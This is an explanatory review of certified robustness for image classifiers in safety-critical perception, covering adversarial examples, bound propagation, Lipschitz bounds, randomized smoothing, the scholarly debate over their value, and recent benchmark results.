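# Whether Certified Robustness Has Made Deployed Perception Systems Safer

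## What a robustness certificate promises

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Some certificates are exact, and others hold with a small stated probability of error. Researchers have produced them since about 2017, mostly for image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers hoped the certificates would make perception systems safer. These systems are the software in a car, an aircraft or a medical device that turns camera or other sensor data into a description of what is there. Whether certificates have made them safer depends a good deal on what the proofs cover.

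### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) revealed the problem that robustness certificates address. Someone could alter an image classifier's prediction more or less at will by searching for the imperceptible change to an image that most increased the network's error. The paper named such altered inputs adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled other networks, even those trained on different pictures, so an attacker may not need a copy of the target model.

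Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made a well-known network change its answer from panda to gibbon by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. They explain this using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. With 150,000 pixel values and weights of size 0.01, shifting every pixel by 0.007, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, moves the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the total by about 0.03, which is why testing with random noise tends to miss the problem. Neural networks are not linear models, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and the same method works on them.

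The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. But they used a single-step attack, and attacks that took many small steps still fooled networks trained this way. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that a new defence then countered the multi-step attacks, and a new attack defeated that defence.

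The clearest case study of the pattern is Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They tested nine defences that had just been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. None came with a proof, but each was supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven worked by hiding the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Some of these passed the image through a clean-up step that had no usable gradient. Since this step left the image nearly unchanged, the researchers ran it as usual in the forward direction, but treated it as making no change when they worked backwards to compute the gradient. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial training held up roughly as its developers had reported, though under attack it classified only 47 percent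 of a set of small colour photographs correctly.

By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty published defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The underlying weakness also remains. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues misled current commercial AI models with images crafted against public models, using techniques about a decade old.

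An attacker needs only one input that fools the network, so a defender has to rule out all of them, which no list of failed attacks can do. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked a small network's reading of a handwritten eight with 200 optimization steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search over the same allowed changes then found an image that the network classified as a two, so the network was not robust on that digit even though a strong attack had failed.

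Wong and Kolter (2017) started much of this field with *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They concluded that attackers are winning if one fooled prediction can have serious consequences, and that the solution is a classifier with a guarantee that no input change up to a given size can fool it, whatever method the attacker uses to find that change.

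### Local robustness and how to measure it

A robustness certificate proves that a classifier F is locally robust at an image x with radius ε, meaning that F assigns the same class to every image within distance ε of x. In symbols, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x). This definition is appealing because it does not depend on any particular attack. It does not depend on the true class either, so a classifier can be robust around an image that it misclassifies.

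"Distance" here nearly always means a pixel norm, a measure computed from the pixel-by-pixel differences between two images. L-infinity is the largest single difference, so an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps at once. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so an L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that an L2 distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. Neither norm measures how much the content of a picture has changed. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, but a person still sees the same scene.

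The certified radius is the distance up to which a certificate holds. It is usually smaller than the distance at which the prediction actually changes, because most practical methods are sound but incomplete, meaning that they never issue a false certificate but sometimes fail to issue a true one.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and with a certificate at the stated radius. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 images correctly, and a certifier proves local robustness at 60, including 50 that the model classified correctly. Clean accuracy is then 70 percent and certified accuracy is 50 percent, because the ten certified mistakes do not count. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy on those images under the worst possible attack of that size. Accuracy against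 the best known attack is an upper bound, which can drop when someone invents a better attack.

### Bound propagation

A toy network shows how the proofs work. It has two inputs, a and b, and two neurons. One neuron computes a + b and the other a − b, and each replaces a negative result with zero, a standard rule in neural networks. The final score is the first neuron's value minus the second's. A positive score means "stop sign" and anything else means "no stop sign". At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2, so the score is 0.8, which means "stop sign".

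Bound propagation passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. Suppose inputs a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 can each move by up to 0.1, an L-infinity limit. Then a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and a − b lies between 0 and 0.4. If the score is the first quantity minus the second, it must be at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A certificate is a proof like this one that the score stays positive, so no allowed change can flip the answer. Real networks are handled the same way, one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues track the midpoint and half-width of each range. They multiply the midpoints by the layer's weights and the half-widths by the weights' absolute values to get the next layer's ranges. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

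The weakness appears when the limit grows to 0.2. Now a + b lies between 0.6 and 1.4, the second neuron lies between 0 and 0.6, and the lowest computed score is 0, so the method gives no certificate. But the toy network is robust out to 0.4. The method lost half of the true radius because it combined the lowest value of a + b, which needs a small a, with the highest value of a − b, which needs a large a. No single input produces both values. In a deep network, this slack accumulates from layer to layer.

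One repair is to track how each neuron depends on the inputs, and to split the problem into cases wherever a neuron may or may not be at zero. If the toy's second neuron is active, the score is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is at least 0.4 because b is at least 0.2. If the neuron is at zero, the score is a + b, which is at least 0.6. The score is positive in both cases, so the certificate at 0.2 can be proved after all. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that software combining this kind of bounding with case-splitting, a method called branch and bound, took first place in the field's annual contest. However, the number of cases can double with every undecided neuron.

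The other fix is to change the network instead of the proof. Gowal and colleagues put the worst-case score into the training objective and found that training then makes even the crude ranges fairly tight. Wong and Kolter had earlier trained against a more refined bound. Their digit classifier had a proven error rate below 5.8 percent on the MNIST test set against any attack within an L-infinity distance of 0.1, meaning that no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

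### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound caps how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If the score can change by at most K per unit of input distance, and it is m above the point where the predicted class would flip, then the input must move at least m/K before the class can change. This distance is the certified radius.

In the toy network, the first layer can stretch an L2 distance by a factor of at most √2, setting negative values to zero cannot stretch it, and the final subtraction can stretch it by at most another √2. Multiplying these factors gives K = 2. The margin is 0.8, so the certified L2 radius is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. In this case the radius is exact, because lowering b by 0.4 brings the score to zero.

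The toy network reaches the product of its layers' caps because its first layer stretches every direction equally. Ordinary layers stretch some directions much more than others, and the direction one layer stretches most rarely lines up with the direction the next stretches most, so the product is usually too high. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) estimated that in a conventionally trained network the computed cap was about 40 times the steepest slope found, which would shrink the certified radius by the same factor. This gap is why researchers emphasize architecture. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), for example, builds networks from layers that preserve distances by design, so that the product of their caps stays tight.

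Comparing published radii requires knowing what K describes. With many classes, K may describe the network's whole list of scores rather than the gap between two of them. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that the radius is then margin / (√2 K), about 30 percent smaller than margin / K, because one score can fall while another rises.

What this family offers is speed. Engineers compute K once, and after that each certificate costs little more than a division.

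### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's insides. It takes any classifier, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the class that gets the most votes. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the top class under noise and p₂ that of the runner-up, Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote's winner cannot change within an L2 radius of

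R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

To see the reasoning behind the formula, suppose there are only two classes and 99 percent of the noisy copies get the label "stop sign". An attacker wants to shift the image so that this share drops below half. The classifier that is easiest to fool has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. For 1 percent of the noisy copies to fall beyond that boundary, it must be 2.33 standard deviations from the image, which is 1.16 units. If the attacker shifts the image by less than that, "stop sign" keeps its majority. Any other classifier with the same 99 percent is at least as hard to fool, so the result holds for all of them. Cohen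 and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so one has to estimate them:

1. Run 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Turn the count into a cautious lower bound on p₁, and treat everything left over as p₂.
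4. If the lower bound is above one half, issue the radius from the formula. Otherwise issue nothing.

With these settings, the chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 0.1 percent. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the cautious estimate of p₁ is slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

The method requires heavy sampling, but it worked on large networks and full-size photographs when the alternatives did not. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify a single picture, compared with 0.15 seconds to classify it by a vote over 100 noisy copies. The certificate covers only the result of the vote, so it does not apply to a product that runs the underlying network once per image without the noise.

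### Test-set certificates, certificates in operation, and regulatory approval

The certified accuracy reported in a paper comes from certificates computed on a test set before deployment. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) explains that, sampling error aside, no attacker confined to the stated radius can push the model's expected accuracy on new images below its certified accuracy, provided three assumptions hold. The new images, before any tampering, must come from the same source as the test images, images of different classes must lie at least two radii apart, and no change within the radius may alter the true class. The first assumption is the fragile one, because deployment images tend to differ from test images even when nobody has edited them, which the field calls natural distribution shift. The guarantee is also an average, so it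 doesn't establish whether the model is robust on any particular frame that a car's camera captures after deployment.

A certificate computed during operation applies to the particular frame being classified. The system classifies each incoming image, tries to certify the result, and uses the prediction only if certification succeeds. Mangal and colleagues prove that an attack within the certified radius cannot change a prediction the system uses. If an attacker altered the image by no more than the radius, then the original lies within the radius of the image the camera delivered. The certificate guarantees one class throughout that neighbourhood, so the model would have given the original the same class.

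Wong and Kolter point out that their version of the check catches every attack within the limit but also flags some images that were not attacked. When a check fails, the system needs a sensible fallback, such as slowing down or calling a human, and an attacker who cannot change the prediction may still be able to trigger that fallback repeatedly. The check must also be fast, because a vehicle cannot wait 110 seconds per frame. Mangal and colleagues consider only Lipschitz methods fast enough for this role.

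Neither sort of certificate is regulatory approval, which is an authority's permission to put a product into service. Certificates and approval are easily confused because researchers call computing a robustness certificate "certification", while engineers in aviation and similar fields use that word for approval. Ladner and colleagues use it in the engineers' sense when they write that formal guarantees are essential for certification in safety-critical applications. A robustness certificate covers one model, one input and one radius, whereas approval covers a whole product and its intended use. An authority could accept certificates as part of the evidence for approval, but a product can have either without the other.

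### From a certificate to fewer accidents

Suppose that a carmaker has certificates for the network that reads road signs. For them to prevent a crash, all of the following have to hold:

1. **The radius is useful.** It has to cover changes big enough to matter on the road, and the model has to remain accurate enough to drive with.
2. **The proof covers the relevant changes.** Fog, glare, a tilted sign and a sticker are not small pixel-norm changes. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers in the physical world can often use stickers or plainly odd inputs, and have no need of invisible ones.
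3. **The prediction is correct.** Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. It earns a certificate everywhere and is useless. More generally, a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, whether or not the current class is the right one.
4. **The software matches the proof.** Many verification methods reason about exact real numbers, as Ladner and colleagues point out, while the running network rounds at every step.
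5. **The whole system benefits.** A steadier sign reader has to lead to better braking and steering. Mangal and colleagues call this question relatively unexplored.
6. **Somebody uses it.** Mangal and colleagues argue for continuing this research, and even they wrote in 2023 that practitioners were deploying vulnerable models anyway and that certified defences were not in wide use.

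## The main views on whether certificates have made perception safer

Mangal and colleagues accept that few practitioners use certificates but still think certificates have practical value. Cullen and colleagues think that certificates do not yet make models secure and might even make them less secure. Other critics think that researchers have been proving the wrong property. Engineers who gather the safety evidence for a whole product tend to treat a certificate as one small part of that evidence.

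### A minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues call pixel-norm robustness a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters, but they do not claim that it makes a model safe. In their view, a model has a fault if a change too small for a person to notice can flip its answer, however well it does otherwise. They also think the fault shows that the model has learned the wrong things. They describe a classifier that recognises dogs by the tennis balls that often appear beside them, and so mistakes a cat with a ball for a dog. Adversarial examples are a more extreme case, because the pixel changes that decide the answer mean nothing to a person. They argue that more training data probably won't fix this, because adversarial examples almost never occur among natural pictures, and the largest models still have the problem.

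Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the usual objections to pixel norms, which are that real attackers can make bigger changes than the norms allow and that few attackers can adjust every pixel. They reply that researchers can at least write a pixel norm down, whereas nobody has a formula for whether two pictures show the same thing. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network to stand in for the missing formula. Engineers could then try to prove, for example, that a driving network brakes whenever the second network detects a stop sign. Mangal and colleagues object to using any network this way, because an attacker could fool both networks at once and the proof would still hold. They add that work on pixel norms carries over to other changes, such as rotation, where researchers can bound the angle much as they bound the change to a pixel.

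They favour proofs in particular because, they argue, proofs end the cycle of attack and defence. They base this on their theorem that, on images from the same source as the test set, no attacker confined to the certified radius can push expected accuracy below certified accuracy. The theorem assumes that no allowed change alters an image's true class and that images of different classes lie at least two radii apart. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog were closer than that, an image halfway between them would be within one radius of both, and no classifier could label it correctly in both cases.

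If an allowed attack turns an image x that counts towards certified accuracy into x′, the certificate guarantees that the model gives x′ the same class as x. The model was right about x, since only correct predictions count. By assumption, x′ has the same true class as x, so the model is right about x′ too. Accuracy under any allowed attack is therefore at least the certified accuracy, since the remaining images can only raise the total.

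In practice, researchers measure certified accuracy on a sample, but the sampling error is small. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives at most a 5 percent chance that the measurement is too high by more than 1.3 percentage points.

The theorem covers only attackers who have to start from a random image. A real attacker who could choose the image would pick one that the model has no certificate for or already gets wrong.

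Many researchers believe that robustness inevitably reduces accuracy. Mangal and colleagues reply that a well-known theoretical result behind this belief assumes overlapping classes, so that two nearly identical pictures can have different correct labels. If the classes are far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust. Klas Leino, a co-author, has also proved that for some such classifier, a simple Lipschitz check gives the exact robustness radius at every point. Mangal and colleagues concede that training may not find this classifier, and that approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone would.

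### More theatre than security

Cullen and colleagues point out that an operator has only the image that arrived, whereas the experimenter in most research papers knows the true class of every test image and knows that nobody has tampered with it. The operator can't use a certificate to rule out a wrong class or tampering, because misclassified and altered images can receive certificates too. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate.

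This is compatible with the proof by Mangal and colleagues that an attack within the certified radius cannot change a prediction that the system uses. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee when the operator knows that the attacker stayed within the certified limit, but they argue that an operator usually doesn't know this. Suppose a system certifies its predictions at radius 0.5, and an attacker moves an image by 3, to a point deep inside the wrong class. The certificate at the new point is valid, but the prediction is wrong, and to the operator it looks the same as an ordinary certified prediction.

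A certificate in one norm may also give little protection in another. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For an image with d pixel values, an L2 radius of r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r/√d. If a picture has 150,000 pixel values and a certified L2 radius of 1, shifting every value by one of the 255 brightness steps moves it an L2 distance of √150,000 / 255, or about 1.5. That is outside the certified radius, even though each value has changed by only the smallest step the file can record.

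Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who can see the certified radius can skip the area inside it and start searching for adversarial examples further out. This seems to be more a reason to keep certificates private than to avoid computing them, and Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

Their broadest worry is about how people will react to the word "guarantee". They think current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may decide it needs no other protection. They compare this with differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics with a provable limit on what the statistics reveal about any one person. Researchers in that field have warned that companies can use such guarantees as advertising.

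Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this but expect complacency to outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are for technical users at this stage, and that better explanations can come later. They answer that people without a technical background already hear these claims and may rely on them. Both answers depend on predictions about how people will behave. Cullen and colleagues present no observations of people becoming careless about certified models, and so few of these models are in use that there may not be many people to observe. They call for research on how users understand certificates, which seems right.

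They do not oppose certificates in principle, but they want researchers to test them on realistic data, compare how much computing different methods need, and build shared, carefully checked software. They also want radii that people can interpret, because an L2 radius of 2 means little unless the reader knows whether other images in the dataset are typically closer than that or much further away.

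### The wrong target

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what real attackers do. People who stream boxing matches illegally can crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the lower quality. Spammers build images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change to a given image, and found no compelling case. Yet well over fifty papers on defences, including some of the first certified ones, assumed an attacker who starts from a randomly chosen image and can change its pixels only within a small norm.

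The usual example in those papers is a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no expertise and works on every car. Car designers have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind blows signs over and some junctions lack signs they should have.

This is a serious problem for the minimum-requirement argument. If a car can drive safely past a junction where it sees no sign, it does not strictly need a sign reader that nobody can fool. A defender of certificates could reply that a car might handle a missing sign and still be dangerous when it reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A subtle alteration might also stay in place for months, while somebody would soon notice a sign lying on the ground.

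Gilmer and colleagues also tested a digit classifier that other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. They changed only the background pixels, leaving the digit readable to a person, and the attack succeeded every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the network. The classifier was adversarially trained and had no certificate, but better pixel-norm certificates would not solve this problem. The background changes were so large in every pixel norm that images of other digits lay just as close to the original, and an accurate classifier can't have a certificate with a radius that large.

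They also objected to defences that reduce clean accuracy. An attacker can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which they call the test set attack. This attack is easier against a model that makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, dissented on this point in a separate subsection, arguing that security depends on more than the number of errors, because some errors are much easier for attackers to find, repeat and transfer to other models. Goodfellow suggested choosing between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by c percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by g points, it improves overall accuracy only when attackers have tampered with more than c/(c + g) of the inputs. For one defended model in the paper, the threshold was 7.1 percent. Few people would guess that attackers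 have tampered with one road sign in fourteen, so on this measure the defence would not be worth using in a car. But the measure counts all errors equally, and an error that an attacker has planned to cause a crash could be far worse than a random one.

Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) explains that such a proof needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a specification, which is an exact statement of what the system should do. It asks what the specification would be for a network that distinguishes people from other objects. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) considers it "very hard, if not impossible" to write one for any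 task that imitates human perception. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues) also names the lack of relevant properties as a main reason formal verification of perception has made so little progress, and proposes using simulators to construct them.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead. For an automatic braking system, Seshia and colleagues write the requirement as

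G [vehicle moving ⇒ distance(vehicle, obstacle) > Δ],

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula does not mention pixels or neural networks. By this standard, many adversarial examples are harmless. Mistaking a van for a lorry violates nothing if the car still brakes in time, whereas failing to see a pedestrian may well do so. The toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019) takes this approach and analyses a perception network as part of the complete vehicle, with a requirement on the vehicle as the test.

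A requirement on the car does not specify what the network must do. Seshia and colleagues have a method for working backwards from the car's requirements to the network, but they say it only shows where to search for failures and does not produce a specification for the network. They therefore still see a use for robustness analysis. They want a version based on the scene, in which similar arrangements of cars, pedestrians and road should produce similar outputs, however different the pixels are.

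### One item of evidence among many

Assurance engineers have to show that a product is safe enough to operate, and they usually combine many kinds of evidence to do it. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view. Its authors include researchers from NASA and the US Department of Transportation, along with Ravi Mangal and Sanjit Seshia, which suggests that people who disagree about pixel norms can still agree on much else.

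One of their main examples is an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and a controller steers accordingly. The safety requirement is that the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. Simulation and field tests work on full-scale systems but do not guarantee anything. Formal verification can provide guarantees, but it cannot handle the largest networks, and cameras, weather and light are hard to model.

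One technique in the survey combines testing with proof:

1. Engineers run the network on a representative set of images and count how often it reports each position when the aircraft is really at another.
2. They turn the counts into probabilities.
3. They combine these with models of the controller and of the aircraft's motion.
4. Software then computes the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

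An analysis of the network, such as a robustness check, can run during operation and filter out inputs on which the network is likely to misbehave. This may lower the final probability of failure, but it does not replace measuring the network's accuracy, and the accuracy figure is only as good as the images used to measure it.

Another technique uses what Mitra and colleagues call a perception contract, a limit, say half a metre, on how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. Engineers prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway as long as the error stays within this limit, and then they collect data on whether it does. Software for verifying neural networks can't prove that the error stays within the limit, because the error depends on the aircraft's real position and the software's proofs cover only the network's calculations. A robustness certificate has the same limitation.

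On this view, a certificate can be useful without being sufficient. The more practical test is whether it strengthens the case for safety more than spending the same money on field trials or an extra sensor would. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about phones that check a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as a picture. The extra checks block some attacks without changing the picture classifier.

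### Common ground and points of division

None of these authors disputes the mathematics of certificates. They all agree that small pixel changes are only part of what can go wrong, and that the safety of the whole system is what ultimately matters. Those who discuss practical use describe very little of it. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used the standard pixel-norm assumptions to secure a real system. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues wrote that certification research was still at a low level of technology readiness.

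Mangal and Seshia, with their respective co-authors, even share the premise that nobody can formally specify what a picture shows. Mangal and colleagues infer that researchers should prove the closest property that they can state, which is stability under small pixel changes. Seshia and colleagues infer that researchers should state a different property, about the whole vehicle. The choice depends largely on whether proving the pixel property brings other benefits with it, and that is an empirical matter. The main points of division are these:

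1. How large certified radii are, and how much clean accuracy they cost. Mangal and colleagues expect better training to shrink the cost, while Gilmer and colleagues regard any loss of clean accuracy as a loss of security unless someone shows otherwise.
2. Whether models with certificates also do better when images change naturally, for example because of fog or a different camera. Mangal and colleagues cite research suggesting that robustness carries over to new conditions. Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that pixel-norm defences generalise even to other kinds of attack.
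3. Whether researchers can certify the changes that matter on a road, such as rotation, weather and stickers. If they can, much of the wrong-target criticism loses its force.
4. How much a certificate is worth when the prediction may be wrong, or when the running software rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact. Cullen and colleagues base much of their case on wrong predictions.
5. Whether a more robust perception model makes the whole system safer. Mangal and colleagues think it can, because models tend to be more accurate on the images where they are robust, and greater accuracy allows stronger safety proofs for the system. Seshia and colleagues would not assume this without tying robustness to a requirement on the vehicle.
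6. Whether any deployed product relies on certificates, and what low adoption means. It could be a sign that the methods are immature, as Cullen and colleagues believe, or that they solve a problem which manufacturers do not have.

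## How large certified radii are and what accuracy they cost

Certified radii have grown since 2017, but on full-size photographs the two radii researchers test most often still amount to less than one brightness step per pixel value. Networks built to achieve them also misclassify many more ordinary images than uncertified networks do.

### The best published results

In January 2026 Hu and colleagues reported the highest figures so far for certificates based on Lipschitz bounds. Their largest LipNeXt networks have two billion parameters (the values learned in training). They trained one for an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and another for a radius of 1, and tested both on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They also trained a network with 512 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, supplemented with artificially generated images.

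For L-infinity limits, Ladner and colleagues list six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the 2026 verification contest. Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, describes them as state of the art. Two of the networks classify TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes. The L2 rows below come from Hu and colleagues, and the L-infinity rows come from Ladner and colleagues.

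| Test images | Distance limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

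Randomized smoothing does better than this on ImageNet. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) put an off-the-shelf image denoiser in front of an off-the-shelf classifier and reached a certified accuracy of 71 percent at an L2 radius of 0.5, which is higher than LipNeXt's accuracy on unperturbed images. The comparison is not quite fair because the two methods used different training data and a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false. Smoothing is also so slow that, as Mangal and colleagues note, researchers usually test it on 1 percent of ImageNet's validation set, or 500 images. With a sample that small, a figure like 71 percent has a standard error of about two points.

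LipNeXt improved on earlier Lipschitz networks more at radius 1 than at radius 36/255. At radius 1, it raised certified accuracy from 14.2 to 22.4 percent. At 36/255, it gained half a point over an earlier network that reached 40.7 percent with 86 million parameters and generated training data. LipNeXt used no generated data on ImageNet, but it needed 23 times as many parameters for that gain.

### What a radius means in grey levels

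Researchers scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so one grey level, or brightness step, is 1/255. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A change with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over all of them, moves each value by 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, which is about 0.66 of one grey level.

Brightening the whole picture by one level is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.52, which is outside a certified radius of 1. Within that radius, an attacker can change at most 65,025 values by one level each, or 43 percent of the values in the picture. At a radius of 36/255, the limit is 1,296 values, or less than 1 percent.

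When a camera rounds each measurement to the nearest level, it moves the image about three times as far as the 36/255 radius. The rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between minus a half and plus a half of a level, so their root mean square is about 0.29 of a level, which adds up to an L2 distance of about 0.44 over the whole picture.

Brightening a picture by one level takes it outside LipNeXt's certified radius, so the guarantee no longer applies, but LipNeXt may still classify the picture correctly. Networks with no certificate usually tolerate much larger changes in brightness, and a network with a small Lipschitz bound should tolerate small ones at least as well.

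The point of a certificate is its proof, which should at least rule out attacks that people can't see. But the proof covers only changes within the certified radius, and an attacker can make larger ones that are still hard to notice. Shifting every value in a photograph by two levels is an L2 distance of 3, and few people would notice it. Cullen and colleagues also observe that current certificates are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks.

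The same radius, spread evenly over an image, also means a smaller change per pixel at higher resolution. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 36/255 changes each by 0.65 of a level, almost the same as a radius of 1 on ImageNet. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at these radii is 81.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 22.4 percent on ImageNet. Because the changes per pixel are nearly equal, most of this gap presumably comes from ImageNet being a harder task, with a hundred times as many classes.

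On a camera frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a perturbation of radius 1 spread evenly would change each value by only a tenth of a level. This may overstate the problem, because doubling a picture's width and height also doubles the L2 distance between any two pictures. A network for larger images might therefore reach larger radii, but somebody would have to train one to show this.

### Why a certificate in one norm says little in another

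Cullen and colleagues give the general rule for converting a certificate. For an image with d values, a radius r in the Lp norm guarantees a radius in the Lq norm of

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r,

and some changes just beyond that distance are outside the certificate.

Converting an L2 radius to an L-infinity radius means dividing by √d, as described earlier. An L2 radius of 1 on a 224-by-224 picture becomes 0.66 of a level per value. Ordinary image files record only whole levels, so the converted guarantee covers only the original picture.

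Converting an L-infinity certificate into an L2 one loses just as much. If a network has an L-infinity certificate of 1/255 on the same picture, every value can change by one level at once, so the certificate covers some images at an L2 distance of 1.52. But it guarantees an L2 radius of only 1/255, or 0.004, because an attacker allowed a larger L2 change could apply all of it to one value and move that value by more than one level. Each certificate covers many images that the other does not.

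This geometry also makes proofs harder for software to produce. Most bound-propagation tools keep a separate range for each neuron, which puts a box around the set of possible values. The set of images within an L2 radius is a ball, and the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 388 times as far for a 224-by-224 colour image. The tool therefore has to prove its claim for combinations of values that no allowed attack can produce.

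Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that tight L2 proofs have so far been possible only for networks trained to have small Lipschitz bounds. Their method tracks how each layer tilts and stretches the ball of possible perturbed inputs, instead of enclosing it in a box. On five small handwritten-digit and CIFAR-10 networks trained without this constraint, it improved verified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percent over the previous best methods, and by more when combined with case-splitting. This suggests that some networks are much more robust than earlier tools could prove. The method has not yet been demonstrated on a network the size of an ImageNet classifier.

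### Where the accuracy goes

Uncertified classifiers are far more accurate. Google's CoCa, published in 2022, classified 91 percent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, and Google's Vision Transformer had reached 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10 in 2020. LipNeXt reaches 57.0 percent on ImageNet and 92.7 percent on CIFAR-10, but certification does not explain the whole gap, because both Google models also learned from very large additional image datasets.

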